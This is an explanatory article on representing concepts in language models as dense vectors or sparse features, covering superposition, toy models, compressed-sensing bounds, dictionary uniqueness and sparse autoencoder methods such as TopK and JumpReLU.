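# Sparse features or dense vectors as representations of concepts

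## What it means to represent a concept by a vector or by a set of features

Neural networks work on lists of numbers. When a language model reads "The meeting is on Wednesday", it turns each piece of the text into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Its layers transform these lists in turn, and the last layer predicts the next word. Such a list is called a vector, and it is dense if most of its entries are not zero. Together, the entries represent that the text is in English, that it mentions a day of the week and that it probably comes from an office, but no single entry has to correspond to any of these facts.

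A concept is a property or thing that a person can name, such as "French text" or "Wednesday". Researchers disagree about the best way to represent one. Some favour a short list of named features that are active on the input and can be used to rebuild the dense vector. Others represent each concept as a single direction or a curved shape in the vector space. Still others read the network's own neurons, or have a model describe the vector in ordinary prose. The choice matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It also matters to people who build search engines, who must decide how to store documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability for its value to AI safety.

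### Vectors, directions and dot products

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer for one piece of input. In a transformer, the design used in modern language models, the most studied activation vectors belong to the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the input's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An embedding is a dense vector that represents a whole word, text or image.

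A vector with two entries can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector with four thousand entries works the same way, but with four thousand axes. A direction is a fixed vector, usually of length one, along which a network writes or reads a concept, if the concept has such a direction.

The dot product measures how far a vector extends in a given direction. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For the vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Two directions of length one have a dot product of 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways.

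*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes two uses of directions, measurement and intervention. A linear probe is a classifier that measures a concept in a vector using the vector's dot product with learned weights. Steering is an intervention that adds a vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A simple way to find a direction that can serve either use is to take the difference in means, which is the average vector of inputs with the concept minus the average of inputs without it.

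Researchers look for directions in the residual stream rather than reading the vector's individual entries because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out the individual axes. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the weights to match, and the computation would stay the same with different numbers in every entry. Some other layers apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so there is more reason to expect a single entry, or neuron, to mean something in those layers.

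Word embeddings provided early and well-known evidence that directions can carry meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a 2013 finding that in a small language model's word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same across such pairs. The model learned this gender direction from training on text, without anyone building it in.

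### The same vector as a sum of a few features

The sparse alternative writes the vector as a weighted sum:

x = a1 z1 + a2 z2 + ... + aM zM

Here x is the activation vector, a1 to aM are fixed directions, and z1 to zM are the strengths of those directions in x, which vary with the input. The set of directions is called the dictionary. The strengths form a sparse code if nearly all of them are zero for any given input, and L0 is the number of nonzero strengths. M can be far larger than the number of entries in x. In practice the sum rarely equals x exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error.

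More than one code can rebuild the same vector. Suppose three evenly spaced directions in a plane, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), stand for "French", "legal" and "about food". The code (1, 0, 0) rebuilds the vector (1, 0), since that vector is just the first direction. The code (2, 1, 1) rebuilds it as well, because twice the first direction gives (2, 0) and the other two add up to (−1, 0). So do (3, 2, 2), (4, 3, 3) and so on without end. The vector alone therefore does not determine whether the text is simply French, or very French, somewhat legal and somewhat about food. A preference for few active features selects (1, 0, 0).

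The preference for fewer active features is an assumption about the input, and it can be wrong. A text that is both French and legal has the vector (0.5, 0.87) and the code (1, 1, 0). If negative strengths are allowed, the code (0, 0, −1), which means "the opposite of food", gives the same vector with one active feature instead of two, so preferring fewer features leads to the wrong code. Ruling out negative strengths restores the right answer in this example.

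Reading the features from the vector is a separate difficulty. The table shows the rounded results of taking the dot product of the vector with each direction instead of searching for a code.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Vector | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
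| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An input that holds only feature 2 gives a reading of −0.5 for feature 1, which should be zero. This error is called interference, and it is unavoidable here because no more than two directions in a plane can all be at right angles to each other. A detector that treats every negative reading as zero gets the single-feature rows right. When two features are present, it detects both at half their strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel, and the vector is the same as for a text with none of the features. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions and accepting some interference, so it depends on few features being active at once.

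The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a diagram of the network's computation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to the distinction philosophers make between a representation's vehicle and its content. If the vector (1, 0) represents being in French, the vector is the vehicle and being in French is the content. It helps to distinguish features from latents. A feature is a property that the network itself is supposed to represent. A latent, which may or may not match a feature, is one unit of a dictionary learned from the network's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to encode each vector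 sparsely and then reconstruct it.

A feature also doesn't have to be a concept with a name. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any reusable unit of information, including any that matter to a network's computation but that people have no words for. A list of named features would leave those units out or give them misleading names.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The debate over how to represent concepts is older than language models. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described two traditional extremes in theories of memory, one neuron for each concept and a "fully distributed, holographic alternative". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argued for distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. In a local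 (or localist) representation, by contrast, each unit of the network stands for one entity.

Hinton and colleagues' main argument for distributed representations was generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees have their own unit, only that unit's connections change, and the network's predictions about gorillas stay the same. If chimpanzees are represented by a pattern that overlaps with the pattern for gorillas, the changed connections also affect its predictions about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the connections of the units shared by all apes, and the liking for onions becomes tied to the units specific to chimpanzees. The same overlap is harmful when the facts are unrelated, and this is called interference. Hinton and colleagues also conceded that the two schemes are hard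 to distinguish, because many units also become active for one concept in a local scheme where activity spreads from each unit to its neighbours. The remaining difference is that a local scheme has a single unit for each concept, to which a name can be attached.

In those examples the researcher picks the patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, let the network find them. The task was to complete statements about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, such as "Colin has-aunt ?". The input had one unit for each of the 24 people, so no two people looked more alike than any others, and the network had to represent each person as a pattern over six inner units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it answered all four remaining questions correctly in one run and three in another. One of the six units separated English from Italian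 people, another tracked the generation and a third the branch of the family, though none of this was explicit in the input. The network learned features useful for its task, which are not always those an observer would list first. For example, no unit encoded the person's sex, probably because every relationship word already fixed the sex of the answer.

A distributed pattern may or may not separate into readable features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows this with an example of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen units, one for each pairing. A compositional code uses eight, four for colour and four for shape, and switches on two at a time. A dense code needs only four on-off units, because four bits have sixteen settings, but its individual units mean nothing in particular and a weighted sum of them cannot pick out most of the colours. People call both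 the eight-unit and the four-unit code "distributed", although only the compositional one has parts an observer can read.

A linear probe for "red" succeeds on the sixteen-unit code by adding up the four red units, though Olah sees no good reason to say that this code has a feature for red. A successful probe therefore shows that a weighted sum can recover the concept, but not that the network represents it.

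Sparse codes came into the subject from neuroscience, as a compromise between local and dense codes. According to *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008), a local code with N on-off neurons can distinguish at most N items, while a fully dense code can distinguish 2 to the power N but is hard to decode and can hold only one pattern at a time. A code in which a small fraction of the neurons is active keeps much of the dense code's capacity. It also learns fast, generalises well and holds several items at once, according to the comparison in Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*.

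The modern method of learning such a code dates from *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), in which Olshausen and Field applied it to photographs of nature. They described each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as a weighted sum of 192 small patterns. An algorithm adjusted the patterns to keep down both the squared error of the rebuilt patch and a penalty for spreading the activity over many patterns. Most of the learned patterns were short edges at particular places, angles and scales, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. The remaining error was 10 per cent of the variance of the images. The algorithm also recovered the parts of artificial images that the two researchers had composed, which is a stronger result than the edges because they knew the correct answer. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis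 set* (1997), covers the case in which there are more patterns than input dimensions and the patterns overlap, as the three spokes do in the plane.

### Describing a network and designing one

Much of this debate mixes the question of how best to describe the dense vectors of an already trained network with the question of which representation to build a new system on. Williams and colleagues make the same distinction between interpreting "black box" models and creating models that are interpretable by design, and they place mechanistic interpretability in the first category. Barez and colleagues also cover design, such as training that limits how many units can be active at once so that less needs to be disentangled after training.

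The same evidence can matter differently depending on whether a sparse code is used to describe an existing model or to build a new system. Suppose a sparse code fails to reconstruct a tenth of each activation vector. If an auditor is looking for signs of deception in a finished model, the missing tenth may contain them. An engineer who builds a search index from sparse codes may have no original vector to match, and would judge the codes by whether the index returns the right documents. A network can also compute with dense vectors because they are efficient and still have an accurate sparse description.

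Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has one correct description. Much of the field talks of finding the "true" features. Williams and colleagues reply that biology uses descriptions at the level of cells, organs and organisms without treating any of them as the single correct one, and that a way of dividing up a network should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems the safer standard for now, because there is no known list of a language model's ingredients to check the features against, as there is for artificial images.

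A "better" representation can mean several things. Readability is how easily a person can use the representation to form correct expectations about the input or the network. Fidelity is how much of the original the representation preserves, both in its numerical values and in how the network uses them. Either is easy to achieve without the other, since a dense vector describes itself with perfect fidelity and a one-word label is perfectly readable. Usefulness depends on the task, such as detecting a known concept, steering a model, discovering an unanticipated concept, or searching documents.

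How a code behaves when concepts are combined is the easiest property to overlook, since most examples involve one concept at a time. In the eight-unit code for coloured shapes, a red circle beside a blue square switches on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so does a blue circle beside a red square. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, because the code records which properties are present but not which object each belongs to. A separate unit for every pairing of colour and shape removes the ambiguity, but each further property then multiplies the number of units.

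## The case for sparse features: more concepts than dimensions

Language models have far too few dimensions to give each concept its own. A vector of 4,096 numbers, a typical width for the residual stream, can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models have learned about people with only modest public profiles, whose names probably account for fewer than one in a million tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. Counting every place, book and chemical too, there must be well over a few thousand useful concepts. But hardly any of them matter for a given sentence, so a network could give each concept its own direction, let the directions overlap slightly, and only occasionally confuse one concept with another.

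This argument rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues split into two claims. Decomposability means an activation vector breaks down into features whose meanings do not depend on one another. Linearity means the vector is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to vector has to be linear.

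Their main reason to expect linearity is how layers work. A neuron takes the dot product of its input with its weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. If an earlier layer represents "French" as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to decode. What a linear layer learns about a direction also applies to every input that contains it, so the layer needs fewer examples.

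According to the superposition hypothesis, there are also more features than dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to 2016 and 2018 studies of word embeddings. In one, Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for each sense.

High-dimensional spaces have plenty of room for the extra directions. Suppose we draw m random directions in d dimensions, with every entry set to plus or minus 1/√d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) reproduces a standard calculation showing that the chance of at least one pair having a dot product larger than μ in size is at most m² × e^(−dμ²/2). With 4,096 dimensions and at least an even chance that no pair exceeds μ, the number of directions this allows rises from 19,800 for μ = 0.1 to about 7 billion for μ = 0.15 and about 4 × 10^17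 for μ = 0.2.

It is harder to establish whether language models use this room. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts the millions of latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as direct evidence of superposition, since the model's vectors have far fewer dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it, so a dictionary with millions of entries will contain millions of directions whether or not the network uses that many. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

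### The toy models

The clearest evidence that networks can work this way comes from models small enough for researchers to know the right answer. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs x, each a list of n feature strengths. Every feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network squeezed the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tried to restore it:

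h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, b shifts each result by a learned constant, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Training reduced the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers set.

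In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were not sparse, it represented the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

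An example with two features and one dimension shows why. The network can either drop one feature or store the two as +1 and −1, so that h = x1 − x2. A positive h then means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. This is exactly right unless both are active, when they partly cancel. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. If the features are equally important, dropping one gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4, and sharing gives p²/3. Sharing therefore has the lower error when p is below 4/7. Its error is about a ninth as large when features are active a tenth of the time (0.003 against 0.031), but four times as large when they are always active (0.333 against 0.083).

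The better choice also depends on how important each feature is. Suppose the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first and each is active 30 per cent of the time. Dropping the minor feature now gives a loss of only 0.008, while sharing a dimension gives 0.017, mostly because the minor feature interferes with the major one. At 10 per cent activity, sharing again gives the lower loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of sparsities and importances and found abrupt switches between dropping the extra feature, sharing a dimension with it and giving it its own dimension, as their own version of this comparison predicted.

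Sharing works because the ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative reading to zero. In other arrangements, a negative b can cancel small positive readings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that, for two features in one dimension, as the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of the variance of both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each.

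Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with only 40 neurons, which shows that superposition can support some computation as well as storage. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results. Shi and colleagues caution that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, without superposition. Rotating a set of perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to several features, even though no two features overlap.

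A more basic limit of the toy models is that Elhage and colleagues built in sparse features, more features than dimensions, and unequal importance. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training produces superposition when the data have this structure, but not whether language has it. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that the neat polygons were partly a quirk of the set-up. They pointed out that superposition is useful because neurons are scarce. A network that could skip the computation for inactive neurons might do as well with a dedicated neuron for each feature. Mixture-of-experts models skip some of this computation by running only some blocks of neurons on each input.

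### How many dimensions recovery needs

The toy decoder makes a single pass over the vector. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries, and researchers in that field have worked out what a more powerful decoder can do.

A sparse code cannot be recovered from its vector if another sparse code produces the same vector. If two codes have at most k active features each, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so they can produce the same vector only if some set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel out. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries. The difference between two codes may then shrink or stretch a little, but it cannot vanish. The three evenly spaced directions for "French", "legal" and "about food"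 lack this property for k = 2 because they add up to zero, which is why (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) had the same vector. Random directions have the property with high probability if there are enough dimensions.

With such a dictionary, the right code is the one whose strengths have the smallest total size among all the codes that rebuild the vector. The search for this code is nonlinear. The strength it assigns to one feature depends on which other features help to explain the vector, so no fixed weighted sum can replace it.

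*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of reading when there are a million concepts (m) and 100 are active at once (k). Its figure for linear reading uses a bound by Garg and colleagues. The table reproduces the arithmetic with natural logarithms. Both formulas leave out constant factors.

| Way of reading | Dimensions needed | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
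|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear search for a sparse code | k × ln(m/k) | 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920 |
| Fixed weighted sums | (k² / ln k) × ln(m/k) | (10,000 / 4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000 |

A width of 4,096 is more than enough for the search but far too small for the weighted sums. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that a model's vectors may well determine its active concepts even though linear probes cannot recover them.

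The 20,000 is less reliable than the 920. The formula's missing constants could be large. In the construction that Garg and colleagues use to prove that linear reading is possible at all, keeping every error below one half would need about 2.3 million dimensions for these numbers. Their lower bound also holds only if the permitted error exceeds √5 × k^1.5 / √m, which is about 2.2 here. Feature strengths only run from −1 to 1, so a decoder that always answered zero would stay within that error, and the example applies the formula outside the range where the theorem holds. Garg and colleagues had in mind a k of the order of log m, which is about 14 here. With ten active concepts the condition is easy to meet, and the formulas give 115 dimensions for the search and 500 for weighted sums, both well below 4,096. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how many concepts are active at once,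 and nobody has measured that for a real model without first assuming a dictionary.

The bound by Garg and colleagues also covers the worst case, in which the active features are those whose interference adds up. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for a typical combination of features, the number of dimensions needed grows only as k × log m, which is about 1,400 if we again drop constants.

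If 100 of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions are active at strength 1, the interference on each reading roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A detector with its threshold at 0.75 would find about 95 of the 100 active concepts and raise about one false alarm among all the others. This is far better than you would expect from the 20,000 figure, but it works only because the active concepts are equally strong. The detector would nearly always miss a concept active at strength 0.3, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 would bring in almost 700 false alarms.

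The common claim that capacity grows exponentially with width holds if the number of active features, k, stays fixed as features are added. If each feature is instead active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features raises k, and Elhage and colleagues derive a capacity that grows only in proportion to width. With each feature active once in 10,000 inputs, as in the million-concept example, that capacity is roughly 1,100 features per dimension.

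### Linearly written, but not linearly readable

A network can represent concepts linearly without a linear probe being able to read them. Garg and colleagues call these two properties linear representation and linear accessibility, and point out that researchers have often treated them as one. Each concept then has two vectors, one that the network uses to represent it and one that a probe uses to read it.

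The direction a network writes a concept along can differ from the best probe for reading it, even without superposition. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Taking the dot product with the cat direction gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The probe (1, −0.75) correctly gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A good probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other concepts, and it need not point along the direction of its own. Two concepts in two dimensions can each have a perfect probe, but with a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, every probe also responds to some of the other concepts.

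Steering depends on the direction along which a network writes a concept, while probing depends on whether a weighted sum can read it, so success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A linear probe can fail even when the vector contains the concept. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe helps little. Most sparse autoencoders compute their latents in nearly the same way as this modified probe, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues examine how these autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts.

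The distinction also weakens part of the original argument. Elhage and colleagues expected features to be linear because the next layer could then select them in one step, but one-step selection requires linear accessibility, the more demanding of the two properties. A network whose layers all read their inputs this way can represent fewer features than the compressed-sensing figure implies. That smaller number could be enough if few concepts are active at once, if each layer needs only some of them, or if small errors do little damage. Vompa also raises the possibility that a network uses features that no single weighted sum can read, since transformers can carry out the step-by-step search of compressed sensing over several layers.

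### When the sparse dictionary is unique

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known, but in a real model nobody knows it. A sparse description would be less useful if many unrelated dictionaries did equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that under certain assumptions there is only one efficient dictionary. They also verified their results in Lean, a computer proof checker.

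Their postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, assumes a dictionary of M directions, called "atoms". Every input's vector must be exactly a weighted sum of at most K atoms, with no negative weights. The atoms must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property, which means that combining them using any list of weights with at most 2K nonzero entries must give a vector whose norm is at least a fixed fraction of the list's norm.

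The theorem also requires that, for every set of K atoms, some inputs use only those atoms, in proportions varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of these inputs. For K = 2, the inputs that use only "tree" and "sidewalk" must not all fall on a few lines through the origin, as they would if the two concepts appeared only in a few fixed ratios.

Peng and colleagues prove that any dictionary that, like the original, is exact and keeps sparse lists from shrinking too far must use at least K active features on some input. If it has the same number of entries as the original and never uses more than K active features, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it has one entry fewer, it must use at least 2K features on some input.

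The proof is essentially a counting argument. The inputs fill out every combination of K atoms, so each combination must fit inside some combination of the rival's entries. This links each atom to a specific set of those entries. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K entries at once, we can pair every atom with a different entry, so the rival has at least M entries.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", would describe the view with one dictionary entry instead of two. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary would then be as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree would take two words instead of one.

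A smaller dictionary can much more than double the number of features needed. They show that, for almost every choice of atomic directions, a dictionary with M′ entries in d dimensions must sometimes use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M features. In a 3,072-dimensional embedding, removing a tenth of the entries raises the maximum number of features needed above 300, however small K was.

The theorem's uniqueness claim allows for larger dictionaries that use K or more features at once. And because K is a maximum over all inputs, a smaller dictionary could give equally short descriptions of most inputs and need longer ones for only a few.

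### If the assumptions fail

The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is so strong that it could even count as evidence against the hypothesis, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. This disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, however, because learned dictionaries are not exact. A further result from Peng and colleagues covers dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible for their size. Such a dictionary still recovers the most common atoms, as long as it uses a suitable number of active features and every atom sometimes appears without each of the others. Their tests of this result's predictions on real dictionaries were encouraging.

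Richness is the hardest assumption to defend. Read literally, it requires infinitely many inputs, because a finite set of codes always lies on finitely many lines. But a model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs. Richness also requires every combination of atoms to occur, and there are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 atoms from a million. Many of these combinations make no sense, and some are contradictory.

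Without richness, the failure depends on which combinations are missing. If every sidewalk has a tree beside it and every tree a sidewalk, always in the same proportion, then "sidewalktree" can replace both words. The shorter dictionary is still exact, because nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two concepts. Rare exceptions would restore the distinction in principle, but a dictionary trained on a finite sample may gain little by learning it. "Christmas" and "December" are closer to this situation than "Christmas" and "algebra".

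Hierarchies cause a milder failure. Every text about a dog is also about a pet, so "dog" never appears without "pet". If a1 and a2 are the directions for "pet" and "dog", with strengths z1 and z2, then for any positive number λ

z1 a1 + z2 a2 = (z1 + λz2) a1 + z2 (a2 − λa1)

Both sides give the same vector with the same number of active features. The direction for "dog" can therefore contain more or less of "pet", and the data do not determine how much. The two features are still active on the same texts, so a person who names features by the texts that activate them would choose the same names. But steering a model by adding the "dog" direction would have a different effect for each λ.

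The postulate itself could also be false. If a concept lies on a curve instead of along a direction, no single atom represents it, although Peng and colleagues argue that several ordinary atoms with correlated strengths can trace out such a curve. If an input involves so many features that their directions start to cancel, the vector no longer determines the code. Even if every assumption holds, the atoms are whatever directions make the description short, and these may not be concepts with names.

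## How a sparse autoencoder finds features and how they get names

A real language model does not come with a dictionary of features, so researchers learn one from its activation vectors, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They do not specify the concepts in advance. Afterwards, another language model usually names each latent based on the texts that activate it.

### From activation vectors to a dictionary

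The first step is to run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors at one place in the network. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) collected 8 billion of these vectors from a small transformer. Training then changes only the autoencoder, not the language model.

For each vector x, the encoder computes the strength of every latent, and the decoder adds up the dictionary directions at those strengths:

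zi = ReLU(ei · (x − b) + ci), for each latent i from 1 to M

x′ = b + a1 z1 + a2 z2 + ... + aM zM

The encoder subtracts a learned constant vector b and takes the dot product of the result with a direction ei, which each latent has for reading. It then adds a learned number ci, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder uses a second set of directions, a1 to aM, and these form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers in small steps to reduce the average of

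|x − x′|² + λ(z1 + z2 + ... + zM)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths, none of which can be negative, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. In the three-direction example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the vector (1, 0) exactly, but their penalties are λ and 4λ.

The autoencoder could lower this penalty without using fewer features. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction cuts the penalty in half but leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping each direction at length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

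Dead latents, which stop responding to any input during training, are another practical problem. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for them and reset their encoder weights to match vectors that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly.

### What a one-pass encoder gets wrong

The encoder makes a single pass over the vector, which is much weaker than the search for a sparse code that compressed sensing relies on. The three directions for "French", "legal" and "about food" show the difference. Suppose the encoder reads along the dictionary directions and all the constants are zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) start training with an encoder whose directions match the dictionary's, although training then changes them.

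| Features present, each at strength 1 | Vector | Readings | Code after the ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "legal" and "about food" | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |

The autoencoder rebuilds the vector for the French text exactly. For the legal text about food, interference halves both feature strengths, so the rebuilt vector is half the size it should be.

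Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the second row but make the first wrong, since its code would become (2, 0, 0). No choice of weights and constants gets every feature alone and every pair right. The latent for "legal" would have to equal 1 for "legal" alone, for "legal" with "French", and for "legal" with "about food". The vectors for these three inputs are points in a plane that do not lie on one line, and a weighted sum plus a constant that equals 1 at three such points equals 1 everywhere in the plane. The latent would therefore also be active on a text that is only French. In thousands of dimensions, two directions usually overlap far less than these do, but many small overlaps can still add up.

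A slower method called matching pursuit solves the example. It picks the direction with the largest reading, subtracts that much of it from the vector, and repeats this on what is left. For the vector (−1, 0), the strengths of "legal" and "about food" are 0.5 and 0.75 after two steps, about 0.88 and 0.94 after four, and approach 1 with further steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a sparse autoencoder built on this procedure.

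Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic search methods but chose the one-pass encoder, partly because it can easily process billions of vectors. They also worried that the search methods were "too strong" and might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas a one-pass encoder works much like one of the model's own layers. This concern is open to doubt because, as Vompa has suggested, a transformer might spread such a search over several layers.

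### Repairing the penalty

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak even without interference. If a single latent should have strength s but has strength z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Templeton and colleagues believed that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harmed their dictionaries. Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would avoid shrinkage. But a small change in strength usually leaves that number the same, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow to lower it.

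One early fix was the Gated SAE (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It calculates whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest readings, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly instead of tuning λ. It also rebuilt vectors more accurately than the ReLU version with the same number of active latents. However, every token gets k latents, even one as simple as a comma. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest readings across a batch of inputs, so that k is only an average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within a batch.

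*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for this purpose. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. Suppose a latent's reading is 1 when its feature is present, and interference can push it up to 0.3 when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false alarm. Lowering the constant ci by 0.3 removes the false alarm but also reduces the genuine reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

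Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 itself. To make up for the missing guidance, they use the readings very close to each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved. They tested dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. At the same L0, JumpReLU rebuilt the vectors more accurately than Gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK.

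These fixes address shrinkage and false alarms, but they don't correct the mistake in the three-direction example. TopK with k = 2 still encodes (−1, 0) as (0, 0.5, 0.5), and a JumpReLU with a threshold above 0.5 would miss both features.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, deal with a side effect of sparsity itself. In a large dictionary, narrow latents tend to break up a general one or take over some of its cases, because this reduces the number of active latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore train several nested dictionaries at once. They choose a series of sizes m1 < m2 < ... < M and add up the reconstruction errors:

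|x − x′(m1)|² + |x − x′(m2)|² + ... + |x − x′(M)|²

Here x′(m) is the vector rebuilt from only the first m latents. The earliest latents have to rebuild every input as well as possible without the later ones, which pushes them to represent general features such as "punctuation mark". Later latents can add "comma" or "question mark", but they cannot fill a gap in the general latent when only the smaller dictionary is used. On Gemma-2-2B, the method kept general latents more intact but slightly increased reconstruction error. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it still does not guarantee that repeated training runs find the same useful features.

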